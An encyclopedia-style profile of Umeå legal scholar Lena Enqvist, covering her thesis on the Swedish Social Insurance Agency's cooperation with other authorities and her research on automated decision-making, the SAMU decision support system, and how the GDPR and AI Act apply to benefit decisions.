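# Lena Enqvist, Swedish legal scholar of automated decision-making and AI regulation

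## Career, research projects and collaborators

Lena Enqvist is a Swedish legal scholar at Umeå University who works on administrative law, the law on how public authorities use their powers and make decisions about people. Part of Enqvist's research deals with automated decision-making, the use of software to make all or part of such a decision. Another part, which goes back to Enqvist's doctorate, deals with sick leave and rehabilitation and hardly touches on software. Legal safeguards mostly presuppose an official who examines a case and is responsible for the outcome. In both areas, Enqvist studies how well these safeguards work when another authority, an outside expert or a computer system takes over some of that official's tasks.

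In the lecture slides *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, Enqvist names social security as a special interest because officials there make many decisions, each of which matters a lot to the person concerned. She worries that digitalisation may shift both responsibility and discretion, the room a law leaves an authority to weigh the circumstances of a case. The authority that comes up most often in this work is Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which decides on sickness, parental and other benefits.

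Two EU laws also recur. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs the processing of personal data. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal ground, which for a public authority is usually a task that the law has given it. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems.

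Enqvist earned a doctorate at Umeå University in 2019 and has stayed there. Enqvist was an assistant professor when the university announced a research grant for a project starting in 2021, and by 2025 was signing articles as docent, a Swedish title for scholars with substantial independent research after the doctorate. According to Umeå University's staff page *Lena Enqvist*, as of July 2026, Enqvist is associate professor at the Department of Law, directs its doctoral studies, co-supervises two doctoral candidates, and teaches administrative, social security and medical law.

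### The thesis on cooperation between authorities

Enqvist's 410-page doctoral thesis, *En myndighet i samverkan* ("An authority in cooperation"), is about how Försäkringskassan works with other bodies, rather than about algorithms. A person on long-term sick leave may need money from Försäkringskassan, treatment from a clinic and help towards a new job from Arbetsförmedlingen, the public employment service. Swedish governments have urged such bodies to work together for decades. Enqvist asked what the law lets Försäkringskassan do when it cooperates with them and what limits the law sets. She also asked whether the rules protect legality, the demand that an authority act only with support in law, and legal certainty, which for her covers predictability, objectivity and equal treatment.

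Henrik Wenander gives the fullest outside account of the answers in *Anmälan Lena Enqvist, En myndighet i samverkan* (2020), a review in the journal *Förvaltningsrättslig tidskrift*. He was the faculty opponent, the scholar who questions the candidate in public at a Swedish defence, and he based most of the review on that discussion, held on 13 September 2019.

Enqvist worked from statutes, their preparatory documents, case law, legal scholarship and the agency's internal guidance. Because the Supreme Administrative Court seldom rules on cooperation between authorities, she relied partly on decisions of the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises Swedish public bodies. The thesis examines what form cooperation may legally take rather than how it works in practice, so it does not measure how often officials overstep the law.

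Under the Swedish constitution, no other authority may determine how an agency decides an individual case that involves the exercise of public power. Enqvist's central legal argument is that this independence also covers how the agency handles the case before deciding it. Authorities may therefore cooperate, but not in ways that change the formal chain of responsibility. The exact limit is hard to determine, and Enqvist concluded that the legal support for cooperation is easier to establish than the limits on it.

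Enqvist used three kinds of cooperation as test cases. In rehabilitation, Försäkringskassan must coordinate the other bodies but cannot command them, and the system works only if they all take part loyally. She found that the GDPR does not greatly hinder the exchange of information, since cooperation is part of the agency's legal task and so serves a public interest, but secrecy rules and the patient's consent still matter. In the investigation of claims, she found a more awkward gap. Försäkringskassan wants doctors to fill in its own certificate form, but Enqvist doubted that the law obliges health care providers to certify anything beyond medical judgments and the facts connected with them. If she is right, doctors may have no duty to assess a patient's capacity for work, although the right to sickness benefit depends on it.

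Enqvist also found weaknesses that changing a single legal provision would not fix. Internal guidelines govern much of the cooperation, and the agency has no duty to publish them as it would binding regulations. Joint teams may end up in something like negotiation over a person's case, which fits badly with insurance that people hold as a right. Claimants may end up in different "lanes" depending on how their case workers cooperate. Lawyers who look only at formal decisions risk missing much of what affects a claimant, because it happens earlier, in meetings and exchanges of files. This risk applies equally to decision support software, which prepares or informs a decision that an official then makes.

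Enqvist advised against new special rules on cooperation and wanted legislative materials, case law and scholarship to make the existing framework firmer. Courts can do little to help with this, however, because they seldom get to rule on the framework. She also thought officials should first ask for the individual's consent, even where the law does not require it.

Wenander praised the thoroughness of the work and its choice of subject. Swedish writers had often discussed agencies' independence from the government, but Enqvist examined their independence from one another. In Wenander's view, she showed convincingly that this matters in practice, because it affects whether a sick person sees several authorities siding with each other. The objections were mostly about form: too much detail in places, overlapping categories, few practical examples, and a last chapter that introduces much new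 material. Wenander also thought that a look at Norway, which has a joint labour and welfare administration called NAV, might have helped, and warned readers not to expect spirited attacks on Försäkringskassan. A more serious objection concerned the agency's statutory task, which Enqvist treats as the outer limit of all cooperation. Wenander would have liked a more concrete account of how to determine what that task is. Without one, the limit depends on how the reader interprets the task.

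### Research projects and collaborators

Software became central to Enqvist's research with HYDE, short for "Human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decision-making systems". Strömgren reported in *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making* that the project had received 5.8 million Swedish kronor from the Swedish Research Council, the main state funder of basic research. The team planned to study decisions in which a person and an algorithm both take part, in policing, social welfare and the moderation of online content. According to Umeå University's *HYDE* (2021), courts and other legal bodies had begun to review such systems and had increasingly found them deficient in transparency, legality and proportionality. The researchers wanted to clarify what the human user is responsible for and how the system affects that person's ability to judge independently.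 This problem resembles the one in Enqvist's thesis, with a machine in place of a neighbouring authority. The project was originally planned to run from 2021 to the end of 2024, but Enqvist's staff page lists it as running to 2025.

Markus Naarttijärvi, who leads HYDE, is Enqvist's most frequent co-author. According to Umeå University, he researches constitutional rights and the rule of law, focusing on where technology, security and human rights meet. The two published six works together between 2020 and 2024, including a chapter in a 2023 book on the rule of law and automated decision-making. Therese Enarsson, a colleague in Umeå who works on fundamental rights, including free speech and the protection of victims online, co-wrote one of the six with them, a 2022 article in *Information & Communications Technology Law*. The fourth member of HYDE, Daniel Nylén, comes from informatics. The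 group met through Umeå's Centre for Digital Social Research, with which Enqvist is still affiliated.

Enqvist leads a separate project on how employees with mental health problems return to work. It is funded by Forte, the Swedish research council for health, working life and welfare, and by Försäkringskassan, whose own powers the project examines. Enqvist discloses both funders in an article from the project. Umeå University's *Legal Dimensions of Collaborative Rehabilitation*, last updated in January 2024, gives 2026 as the end date, while the newer staff page gives the project's dates as 2024 to 2028. Försäkringskassan's *Rättsliga dimensioner av rehabiliteringssamverkan* lists the research questions: how far the agency can, should or must cooperate with employers; how far employers must cooperate with the agency; what changes when an employer brings in occupational health services; which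 sanctions can make employers and employees take part; and how the law balances an employee's privacy and autonomy against the duty to cooperate.

From 2025 to 2027 Enqvist is also taking part in a study of how the state oversees the bodies that run unemployment and social insurance, funded by the Swedish Unemployment Insurance Inspectorate. The University of Borås' *A policy community or audit for accountability?* appears to describe the same study. According to that description, the inspectorates for unemployment insurance and social insurance cannot close down activities they review. Without that power, an inspectorate may come to depend on the body it inspects, and the researchers want to know how this affects accountability. If both descriptions refer to the same study, the funder is again one of the bodies being studied.

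Since 2025 Enqvist has belonged to "The Rule of AI", a research cluster within WASP-HS, a Swedish programme for research on AI in the humanities and social sciences. Örebro University's *WASP-HS Cluster "The Rule of AI"* lists six participating universities and institutes and two lines of work: how regulation shapes AI systems, and how regulators and companies use AI to enforce rules or comply with them. Enqvist gave a talk, "AI in Public Administration; Administrative Law on AI", at the cluster's workshop on 1 June 2026, according to the programme in Örebro University's *WASP-HS Research Cluster "The Rule of AI"* (2026).

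Enqvist's main collaborators on digital administration outside Umeå are the Danish legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and the Finnish legal scholar Markku Suksi. In 2025 Enqvist and Motzfeldt published an article in the *European Review of Digital Administration and Law*, and all three wrote a short piece that precedes it in the same issue. Enqvist is an associate editor of that journal and also an editor of *Förvaltningsrättslig tidskrift*, the Swedish journal of administrative law, which was founded in 1938 and had published the review of Enqvist's thesis. Lawpub's *Articles by Lena Enqvist* includes a 2020 comment written for the Swedish journal on a Supreme Administrative Court case about the right to have a social insurance decision reconsidered.

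Enqvist has long worked on social insurance with Ruth Mannelqvist, a professor of law at Umeå. They wrote together as early as 2013, six years before Enqvist's doctorate, and again in 2017 and 2020. In 2024 Enqvist wrote the editors' reflections for a special issue on social insurance with Martina Axmin and Anna-Sara Lind, who had sat on the committee that graded Enqvist's thesis.

### Work capacity and occupational health

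Automation is a smaller part of Enqvist's work than her English-language articles on the subject suggest. The Umeå publication list of July 2026 includes four articles that she wrote alone in 2025 and 2026, all about capacity for work or occupational health services and all in Swedish-language or Nordic journals. She wrote her work on digital administration from those years with co-authors.

In *Att bedöma arbetsförmåga vid psykisk ohälsa* (2025), Enqvist notes that psychiatric diagnoses have been the most common cause of sick leave in Sweden since 2014 and make up half of all ongoing cases. To receive sickness benefit, a person must have lost at least a quarter of their capacity for work through illness. Assessors often reach different results when they judge this loss in people with conditions such as stress-related exhaustion, which has a mix of biological, psychological and social causes.

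Employers face a version of the same task before Försäkringskassan does, because they pay for roughly the first two weeks of sick leave. In *När krävs extern expertis?*, Enqvist (2026) analyses this earlier assessment, in which the employer must decide whether the employee is ill, whether their capacity to do this particular job is reduced, and whether the illness causes the reduction. For the first week the employer cannot, as a rule, demand a medical certificate, and even a later certificate need not name the illness. The employer therefore weighs evidence, often little more than the employee's own word, against a fairly low standard of proof, and then compares the limitations with the tasks of the job, without making a medical judgment. This is harder with mental illness. The Swedish Labour Court has accepted that a person who could do the job may count as unfit for work if they need to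 stay away from it to recover, and a manager can hardly observe that need.

Occupational health services could supply the missing expertise, but Swedish employers must engage them only where working conditions require it. Enqvist regards this open wording as a deliberate compromise, since workplaces differ so much in size and means, but still finds the law needlessly unclear on when an employer must engage these services.

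Employers that call in occupational health services also choose and pay the provider. Enqvist (2025), in *Företagshälsovården som en oberoende expertresurs*, examines how the law addresses this. The Swedish Work Environment Act defines occupational health services as an independent expert resource, but the definition places no duty on anyone, and Enqvist found no direct mechanism to enforce it. An International Labour Organization convention that Sweden has ratified goes further and requires full professional independence from employers and workers. In 2004, a Swedish government inquiry proposed writing professional independence into a new statute, but the legislature never acted on it. As a sign of the problem, Enqvist cites a trade union magazine's 2019 report about psychologists who felt that employers wanted assessments as a pretext for dismissals, but adds that nobody has studied how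 common this is. The case for reform therefore rests more on the structure of the law than on proof of widespread abuse. Enqvist proposes that the law require the services to keep their independence and employers to respect it, but acknowledges that a rule alone cannot guarantee independence.

Supervision of occupational health experts depends on the task they are doing. In *Företagshälsovårdens rättsliga konturer* (2026), Enqvist shows that the stricter accountability rules for health care apply when health-care staff, or people working closely with them, carry out prevention, investigation or treatment for medical reasons. Most other tasks fall under work environment law, which sets few rules on staffing and organisation. In a team of nurses, psychologists and ergonomists, both sets of rules can apply to different parts of one employee's case, and Enqvist argues that the law needs clearer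 criteria for deciding which applies.

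## How legal rules are turned into software

Swedish authorities made their first fully automated decisions in the 1970s, but the general law on administrative procedure did not mention such decisions until 2017. Enqvist describes how the law has adapted, and where it still has gaps, in her chapter on Sweden in *Public Digitalisation in a legal perspective*, a 2024 Nordic Council of Ministers report on seven Nordic and Baltic countries.

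### What Swedish law permits

For years it was unclear whether an authority needed a specific statute to automate decisions. Such statutes existed for social security, tax and transport, while authorities in other sectors automated decisions without one. In 2014 a government inquiry, the E-delegation, concluded that no statute was necessary and recommended repealing the existing ones, but some stayed in force. Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 then settled the general question by allowing one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision.

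Enqvist calls Section 28 declaratory, because it confirms an existing practice and sets no conditions for it. It excludes no type of decision, so whether an authority may automate a particular decision depends on other law, such as the rules on data protection, equal treatment and the right to be heard. Some of these rules exclude software indirectly. According to Swedish legislative materials, the rules on adoption investigations mean that only a natural person can carry out such an investigation. A similar limit applies, according to the same materials, where a child has a right to express an opinion, since software could hardly ensure that the authority takes the child's views into account.

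Municipalities had to wait longer because their officials decide under powers that the elected council delegates to them, and the Local Government Act did not provide for delegation to a machine. The prevailing view was that this ruled out fully automated municipal decisions, although some municipalities already used them for income support. An amendment in mid-2022 allowed delegation to automated systems for most municipal work, with exceptions including procurement and decisions that cannot be appealed.

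The duty to give reasons has probably done more than Section 28 to determine which decisions authorities automate. Under Section 32 of the same act, an authority must give reasons for any decision that affects a person more than insignificantly, unless reasons are obviously unnecessary. It should state which circumstances mattered, how it evaluated them and, as a rule, how it assessed the person's objections. Such reasons are hard to generate automatically in a complex case. An authority can usually omit them when it grants exactly what an applicant asked for, based on the applicant's own information. Enqvist thinks this helps explain why most automated decisions in Sweden favour the applicant. She also sees a trend towards automating adverse decisions, which require proper reasons.

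The Swedish Migration Agency used software to decide complaints from people whose cases had been delayed. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the system had rejected every complaint and could not take individual circumstances into account. The rejections stated only that the agency had not yet had time to decide the case, without explaining why. The Ombudsman concluded that the agency was in practice circumventing the legal remedy for delay, and the agency partly changed its procedure. Enqvist notes that the breach was too obvious for the case to offer much guidance. The Ombudsman did not need to discuss how to tell real reasons from fictitious ones, a question that will matter in less clear cases.

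No general Swedish rule expressly requires an authority to test, before using a system, whether it produces lawful decisions. EU law fills part of this gap. The GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and in 2019 the Swedish data protection authority found that the municipality of Skellefteå had breached this duty when it used facial recognition in schools. Courts add little because they correct individual decisions without reviewing the systems that produced them. Most guidance so far has come from supervisory bodies such as the Ombudsman, whose criticism is not binding.

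Another dispute concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person but allows a member state to authorise them if its law contains suitable safeguards. The Swedish government maintains that the general rules on hearing, correction and appeal are sufficient, but the data protection authority questioned this. Part of the disagreement is about a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, which states that the safeguards should include human intervention. Enqvist considers it debatable whether Sweden must legislate for human review, and does not claim that Swedish law breaches the GDPR.

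A 2018 inquiry proposed that authorities be required to ensure they can provide information on how they use algorithms that affect decisions, but no such provision followed. Enqvist wants the legislature to return to that question and the government to examine who should carry out human oversight, when, and whether they should check the system or its output. She wants the government's review to extend beyond AI. Much of Sweden's automated decision-making uses rule-based systems, which apply conditions that people wrote in advance. These systems will probably fall outside the AI Act, though they can be just as rigid as AI systems.

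### Regulation of, for and in technology

Enqvist set these problems in a broader context in the lecture *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, which distinguishes three relations between law and technology. The programme of the 2026 Responsible Machine Learning Winter School in Umeå lists the lecture for 12 March. Naarttijärvi had lectured at the school under the same title a year earlier.

Regulation *of* technology sets the legal conditions for building and using it. It includes the AI Act, but also rules that never mention computers, such as Section 32, which influences what decisions authorities automate.

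Regulation *for* technology means drafting law so that computers can apply it. Legislators may choose thresholds that match the available data, set out conditions in decision tables, or publish an authoritative machine-readable version alongside the legal text. Enqvist uses an eighteenth-century Swedish provision on releasing pigs into an acorn forest as an early example of law that would be easy to compute. Detailed rules like this are easier to code than general principles, but they leave gaps, encourage rigid application, and handle unforeseen cases less well. In the Nordic Council of Ministers report, Enqvist warns that legislators may simplify a law so much to suit computers that it no longer achieves its purpose or unintentionally discriminates.

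Regulation *in* technology is the rule as it operates inside the software. Programmers have to decide, for instance, which data field stands for a legal concept and what should happen when that field is empty. Their choices determine what the system permits or blocks. Naarttijärvi calls the resulting change "normative refraction", by analogy with light bending as it passes from air into water. Enqvist credits the idea to his chapter "Situating the Rule of Law in a Context of Automated Decision-Making" in *The Rule of Law and Automated Decision-Making* (2023). According to the lecture abstract in the Responsible Machine Learning Winter School's *Responsible AI & ML*, legal norms refract in this way as they become system logic and data practices.

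In one example from the Nordic Council of Ministers report, the Swedish Transport Agency's system sent payment reminders to addresses in the road traffic register. Some of these were wrong, although the population register held the correct ones. After two letters were returned at least two months apart, the system stopped writing to the person but still passed the debt on for enforcement, even though the authority was supposed to send a reminder first. These people missed the reminder because of which register the system used and how it was set to handle returned mail.

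Drafting law for computers could prevent some of these mistakes, because programmers would have less to interpret. Enqvist fears that it could also get people used to legal norms being embedded deep in software, where it is harder to see and contest how they were translated. She adds that a system can comply with every rule about its design and still produce unlawful decisions.

### Explanations, predictions and legal reasons

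Developers often respond to worries about opaque systems by making the systems explainable. Enqvist distinguishes explaining a system from giving legal reasons for a decision. An explanation shows how the system works, what influenced its output and where the uncertainty lies. Giving legal reasons for a decision means stating the facts and the rule that legally justify it. The two overlap, and a legal decision may need both, because the official who uses the system, the person affected and a later reviewer need to understand different things.

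Under Swedish law on access to documents, a person may obtain a system's source code and still not know why their claim failed. In 2020 an administrative court of appeal held that the source code of the system that the municipality of Trelleborg used for income support was an official document, and that business secrecy did not prevent its release. Another appeal court, however, refused to release the software behind decisions on dental care subsidies, because it could reveal ways around the controls. Section 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, entitles people to the legal grounds of a decision but not to the logic of the system.

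The lecture's other distinction is between prediction and subsumption, the lawyer's term for applying a norm to facts. A predictive model uses patterns from past cases with known outcomes to assign a new case a score or category based on its features. People have grounds to trust the model if it performs well on new data. In subsumption, an official establishes the relevant facts, interprets the concepts in the rule, decides whether the facts fall under them and determines the legal consequence. The result's authority comes from sound reasoning and a fair procedure.

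A prediction needs more than accuracy to be a lawful decision. In an invented example, an authority trains a model on old benefit claims and tests it on 1,000 others that officials have already decided. The model matches the officials' outcome in 950 of them.

The 50 mismatches show only that the model and the officials disagreed, not that the model was wrong. Suppose lawyers re-examine these claims. In 25, they find that the official misapplied the law and the model was right. In 15, the model was wrong. In the other 10, the law allowed either outcome.

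The lawyers then check the 950 matches and find 60 in which both outcomes were wrong, because the model had learned a common mistake from the old claims. In total, the officials got 85 claims wrong and the model 75, figures that nobody could have worked out from the 95 per cent match rate.

In the other 890 matches the outcome was lawful, but the model still gave no legal reasons for it. It may have predicted "grant" from the claimant's age and postcode because these correlated with past grants. An explanation tool could correctly show that the postcode raised the score, but a postcode is not a legal ground for a benefit. Someone would still have to establish the facts and show that they meet the conditions in the law.

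COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from a European research project on computational law, supports and extends Enqvist's distinction. It treats law as a practice of argument that neither statistics nor logic can replace, so its challenge also applies to rule-based systems. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, is more permissive. He argues that authorities can use AI even for discretionary decisions where the discretion involves correlations, and that EU, US and Spanish rules do not prohibit this. The two positions are partly compatible. If a statute makes a decision depend on how likely an event is, a statistical estimate is evidence of a legally relevant fact. The authority must still explain why the estimate is reliable enough and what follows from it under the statute.

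The distinction applies most directly to AI-driven systems, whose outputs depend on patterns learned from data. Rule-based systems check conditions one by one, which is closer to subsumption, and can list the conditions that a claimant did not meet. Their weakness is that people decide how to interpret each condition before the claimant applies.

### Discretion and proportionality

This weakness matters most where the law gives an authority discretion. In *Discretion, automation, and proportionality* (2023), from the HYDE project, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi connect the problem to proportionality, the requirement that a public measure not burden a person more than its aim justifies. Constitutional and human rights law, administrative law and data protection law all contain versions of this requirement. They identify four stages at which it applies: when the legislature makes the rule, when an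 authority introduces a system, when the authority decides a case, and during later review.

Passing the proportionality test at one stage does not guarantee passing it at the next. A rule may be reasonable for most people and still be far too harsh on one person. An official with discretion can take that into account, while a rule-based system can respond only to circumstances its designers foresaw and it has data on. Enqvist and Naarttijärvi conclude that proportionality is a further reason to keep human oversight of automated systems. They also expect more from the overseer than the phrase "human in the loop" usually implies. The overseer must know the context of the case and check that the outcome is proportionate, which may be much harder than more limited oversight.

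*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence*, argues that automation changes the relations between the people involved and can restrict the discretion that the legislature expected someone to use. The article rejects the idea that discretion passes from officials to algorithms, because an algorithm has no discretion. This view is useful because it directs attention to people who can answer for their choices, such as a manager who approves a cut-off in the code and so decides in advance what officials would otherwise have weighed case by case.

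### Inconsistent officials and uniform errors

A defender of automation can reply that human officials often fall short of these standards too, and that fixed rules at least treat like cases alike. Enqvist's chapter for the Nordic Council of Ministers contains good evidence for this. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office reviewed automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver's permits. It found that automation had made the work more efficient and had improved legal certainty in some respects, because decisions were more uniform. The Ombudsman regularly criticises officials for giving reasons that are too brief, or that repeat the legislation without applying it to the case. In 2022 the Chancellor of Justice, who supervises authorities on the government's behalf, found that three criminal investigation authorities often failed to pass on decisions affecting driving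 licences, and recommended more automation as a remedy.

Enqvist's argument does not depend on officials being consistent. For her, equal treatment includes taking account of relevant differences between people, which uniformity alone does not achieve. The Migration Agency's system was uniform in that it rejected everyone who complained of delay. A careless official also affects only their own cases, while a mistake in code recurs in every case that meets the same condition until someone notices it. The National Audit Office found that authorities did little to check whether their automated decisions were correct, so such a mistake could last a long time.

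This answer is convincing for decisions that require someone to weigh circumstances. It is much weaker where a benefit depends on a few clear facts, such as age or a registered address, because there is little to weigh and an official mainly adds delay and the chance of a mistake. For decisions between these extremes, the choice between officials and software depends partly on how often each gets the same kind of claim wrong, and legal analysis cannot establish that. The human review that Enqvist and Naarttijärvi favour would also bring back some of the inconsistency that automation had removed.

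## Automating decisions on social security benefits

Försäkringskassan fully automated the general child allowance in 1979. The allowance is a fixed sum for every child under 16, so the software has little to check. The agency now handles about 99 per cent of dental care subsidy cases and between 65 and 71 per cent of parental benefit cases without an official. No benefit runs entirely without officials, because the software stops when data are missing or seem unreliable. Where the law requires an individual judgment, such as an assessment of someone's capacity for work, the agency automates only part of the process.

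Three of Enqvist's studies cover successive steps in a claim: the application, the medical evidence and the decision. These legal analyses identify risks and gaps in protection but do not measure how often automation harms claimants.

### The application

In *Striking the Balance*, Enqvist (2023) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Data are factually accurate if they are true, and have what she calls "structural accuracy" if their format lets a computer process them. A true statement in the claimant's own words may lack structural accuracy. An official reading an application can work out that "half days" and "mornings only" may describe the same working pattern, but software usually needs the answer in a fixed format.

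Rule-based systems are especially sensitive to this because their designers also fix in advance how much weight each piece of evidence carries, so one wrong entry can change the result.

Försäkringskassan has good reasons to want better data. A Swedish government delegation estimated in 2019 that faulty or outdated information caused about three quarters of the value of wrongful welfare payments, though the figure covered both manual and automated handling. Claimants already risk criminal liability for giving false information, but many mistakes happen because they do not know what is relevant. Agency staff told the delegation that online applications put more of the responsibility on claimants, because no official talks to them and notices inconsistencies.

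The agency has responded with online forms whose tick boxes and drop-down menus match the conditions for the benefit. These help claimants who do not know what to include, and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, recommends predetermined choices as one way to improve accuracy. The forms cause difficulty when none of the choices fits.

A legal expert at Försäkringskassan told Enqvist and her colleague Daniel Nylén that the agency's lawyers had insisted on limits to standardisation. The agency offers paper versions of its forms and includes free-text fields, but online these fields usually appear only after the claimant makes an extra choice. The agency does not want claimants to feel they must write something, because free text often sends the case to an official.

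Two of the agency's internal reviews from 2019 show how this can go wrong. In one, auditors found that the online form for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay home with a sick child, had no free-text field, so parents could not explain a complicated employment situation that might affect their right to payment. The other review covered partly automated sickness benefit cases. In nine per cent of them, the agency had missed information in free-text fields or attachments, such as a different period of illness or a statement that contradicted the medical certificate. That figure is the closest the article comes to measuring harm, but it does not measure how many of these claimants received a wrong decision.

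Since 2022 the agency has also used software that estimates how likely an application is to contain mistakes before the parent signs it. If the risk is high, the parent sees a message recommending that they revise the details, but they can still submit them unchanged. Enqvist points out that such a message both helps and controls claimants, because it influences how they present their case.

The legal problem concerns two principles of good administration. The right to be heard entitles claimants to put their case before the authority decides, and the duty of care requires the authority to establish and assess all the relevant facts. Enqvist argues that a duty to accommodate what claimants need to say can be derived from these principles, although no Swedish rule expressly requires a free-text field. If there is such a field, the authority must also consider what people write in it. She suggests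 that it may be better not to automate a process that works only with highly structured data.

Claimants can ask for a correction or reconsideration afterwards, but they first have to discover the problem themselves. Enqvist wants authorities to prevent such problems when they design the form. She accepts that tick boxes pose little risk where the conditions are clear and easy to verify. She presents her Swedish cases as illustrations rather than proof of a general effect.

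Later material supports her premise that automation depends on structured data. According to Försäkringskassan (2026), a report by the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate found that the design of the benefit rules and a shortage of reliable digital information limit further automation. Software that reads free text could ease the shortage. Försäkringskassan (2025) described a prototype that would sort cases by claimants' free-text answers. Claimants could then use their own words, but the software might misinterpret them.

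### The medical evidence

Försäkringskassan already uses AI to read another kind of free text, the medical certificate. In *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar* ("Black boxes and blind spots", 2024), Enqvist examines SAMU, a decision support system for two benefits that compensate for long-term loss of work capacity. Sickness compensation requires a permanent loss. Activity compensation is for people aged 19 to 30 and requires a loss likely to last at least a year. For both, as for sickness benefit, people must have lost at least a quarter of their work capacity.

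The officials who assess this usually have no medical training. They follow a model called the DFA chain, which links a diagnosis to an impaired function and then to a limitation in what the person can do. Depression, for example, may impair concentration, which may prevent someone from following instructions. Doctors describe these links in very different ways, and SAMU is meant to help officials find them. The agency uses it only for claimants with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. Such diagnoses accounted for 90 per cent of new grants of activity compensation in 2022.

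SAMU consists of several language models, each trained to recognise one category in the World Health Organization's classification of functioning (ICF). Specialists first labelled passages from medical certificates by category. From these passages, each model learned which words and sentence structures tend to go with its category, and it now estimates how likely a sentence in a new certificate is to belong to that category. The official sees the full certificate in one view and the system's analysis in another, with relevant passages listed under "functions" and "activities". SAMU does not recommend whether to grant the benefit.

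Enqvist identifies three legal risks. The first is that SAMU gives the DFA chain more weight than it has in law. Neither benefit requires a complete chain, as the Supreme Administrative Court made clear in a 2022 ruling on sickness benefit. But an official who sees every certificate arranged along the chain may start to treat a missing link as a reason for refusal.

The second risk comes from what SAMU cannot detect. When Enqvist wrote, SAMU had models for 7 of about 20 mental impairments and 14 of about 80 activity limitations in the classification. It did not cover physical conditions, which a person with a psychiatric diagnosis may also have. It also does not compare the certificate with the demands of jobs on the labour market, although the law requires this.

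SAMU can also miss passages within the categories it does cover. If its developers set it to flag passages readily, officials get more irrelevant ones. A stricter setting flags fewer irrelevant passages but misses more of the relevant ones, particularly where a doctor uses unusual wording. One developer, surprised by the variety of wording, told the researchers that the training certificates contained about 9,200 ways of describing emotional functions alone.

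The third risk is that officials concentrate on separate fragments and lose sight of the person as a whole. SAMU processes each certificate individually, but Enqvist does not regard this as an individual assessment in the legal sense, because that requires someone to interpret the passages together and in context.

The safeguards the article describes depend mainly on the officials, who must read the whole certificate, know what SAMU leaves out, and make up for it in their own assessment. Försäkringskassan tells them that the system does not cover every category and that its results are only probabilities, and they are free to disregard the system. Enqvist worries that officials under time pressure may read only the highlighted passages. She also calls for closer legal study of individual decision support systems, so that officials know where to be especially careful.

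Enqvist does not claim that any of this has led to wrong decisions. She notes that internal guidelines and the DFA chain standardised these assessments long before SAMU, so its additional effect may be small. The effect may even be positive if officials used to overlook passages that the system now highlights. She relies on agency reports and interviews with staff who helped develop and introduce the system, which are not enough to establish its effect on decisions. A test in which officials assess the same certificates with and without SAMU would be more informative.

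### The decision

In *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* (2024), Enqvist compares the EU rules for two common arrangements. In one, a rule-based system decides a claim by itself. In the other, an AI-driven system such as SAMU assists an official, who decides the claim.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, that it prohibits them. To fully automate a decision, a public authority therefore normally has to rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data must also serve a substantial public interest.

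Enqvist infers from the judgment that a general provision such as Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act is not enough by itself. It and other legislation must together make clear which personal data the authority processes and what safeguards apply. Benefits legislation can supply this detail without mentioning the GDPR, so replacing officials with software does not necessarily require a new statute. Enqvist concludes that Article 22 is a fairly low barrier to automation for a benefits agency whose tasks are already set out in law.

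The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI. The central element is that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Machine learning meets this definition and most rule-based systems probably do not, although Enqvist notes that this depends on how the particular system is built.

The Act's high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system can belong to this category even if an official makes the final decision, but it is unclear how closely the system must be involved in that decision. Enqvist doubts that the category includes Insight, which checks draft decisions for quality problems at the US Social Security Administration. She considers SAMU more borderline, and assumes for her analysis that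 most systems which assess aspects of eligibility are high-risk. Like the February 2024 draft that her article uses, the adopted Act exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment, unless they profile people, so it remains uncertain whether SAMU is high-risk.

A hypothetical claim illustrates how the difference affects a claimant. A 25-year-old with depression applies for activity compensation. Her doctor writes that she can work seven hours on a good day but cannot leave home on two working days out of five. She could work 21 hours of a normal 40-hour week, a loss of 47.5 per cent.

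Suppose first that a rule-based system decides the claim. The form has a field for hours of work per day, and the doctor enters "seven". The form has no field for the days she cannot work at all, so the system compares seven hours with eight, calculates a loss of 12.5 per cent and refuses the claim.

Now suppose an official decides the claim with the help of an AI-driven system. The system highlights the sentence about seven hours but misses the one about staying at home, which the doctor phrased unusually. The official reads only the highlighted text and refuses the claim. The claimant suffers the same loss in both versions, but different EU rules apply.

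| EU rule | Rule-based system decides alone | AI-driven system assists an official |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: legal ground for using personal data | Required | Required, also for personal data used in training |
| GDPR: impact assessment | Normally required | Normally required |
| GDPR, Article 22: authorisation and safeguards in law | Required | Usually not required if the official makes a real assessment |
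| AI Act: duties on data quality, documentation and accuracy | None | Apply if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act: assessment of effects on fundamental rights | None | Required if the system is high-risk |

In the rule-based version, neither law directly requires the agency to test whether its code matches the conditions for the benefit. The GDPR's requirement that data be accurate helps only partly, because "seven hours" is accurate but incomplete. The claimant could ask the agency to complete the information, but only after discovering what was missing.

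In the AI-driven version, the claimant usually loses the protection of Article 22 because an official signed the decision. The claimant keeps it if the official's involvement is a formality, such as routinely approving whatever the system proposes. *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about credit scores, may widen this exception. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. However, highlighted passages are further from a decision than a score, and Enqvist thinks Article 22 is unlikely to cover systems like SAMU. If SAMU also fell outside the high-risk category, the AI Act's main duties would not apply either, and the claimant could rely only on the GDPR's general rules and national administrative law.

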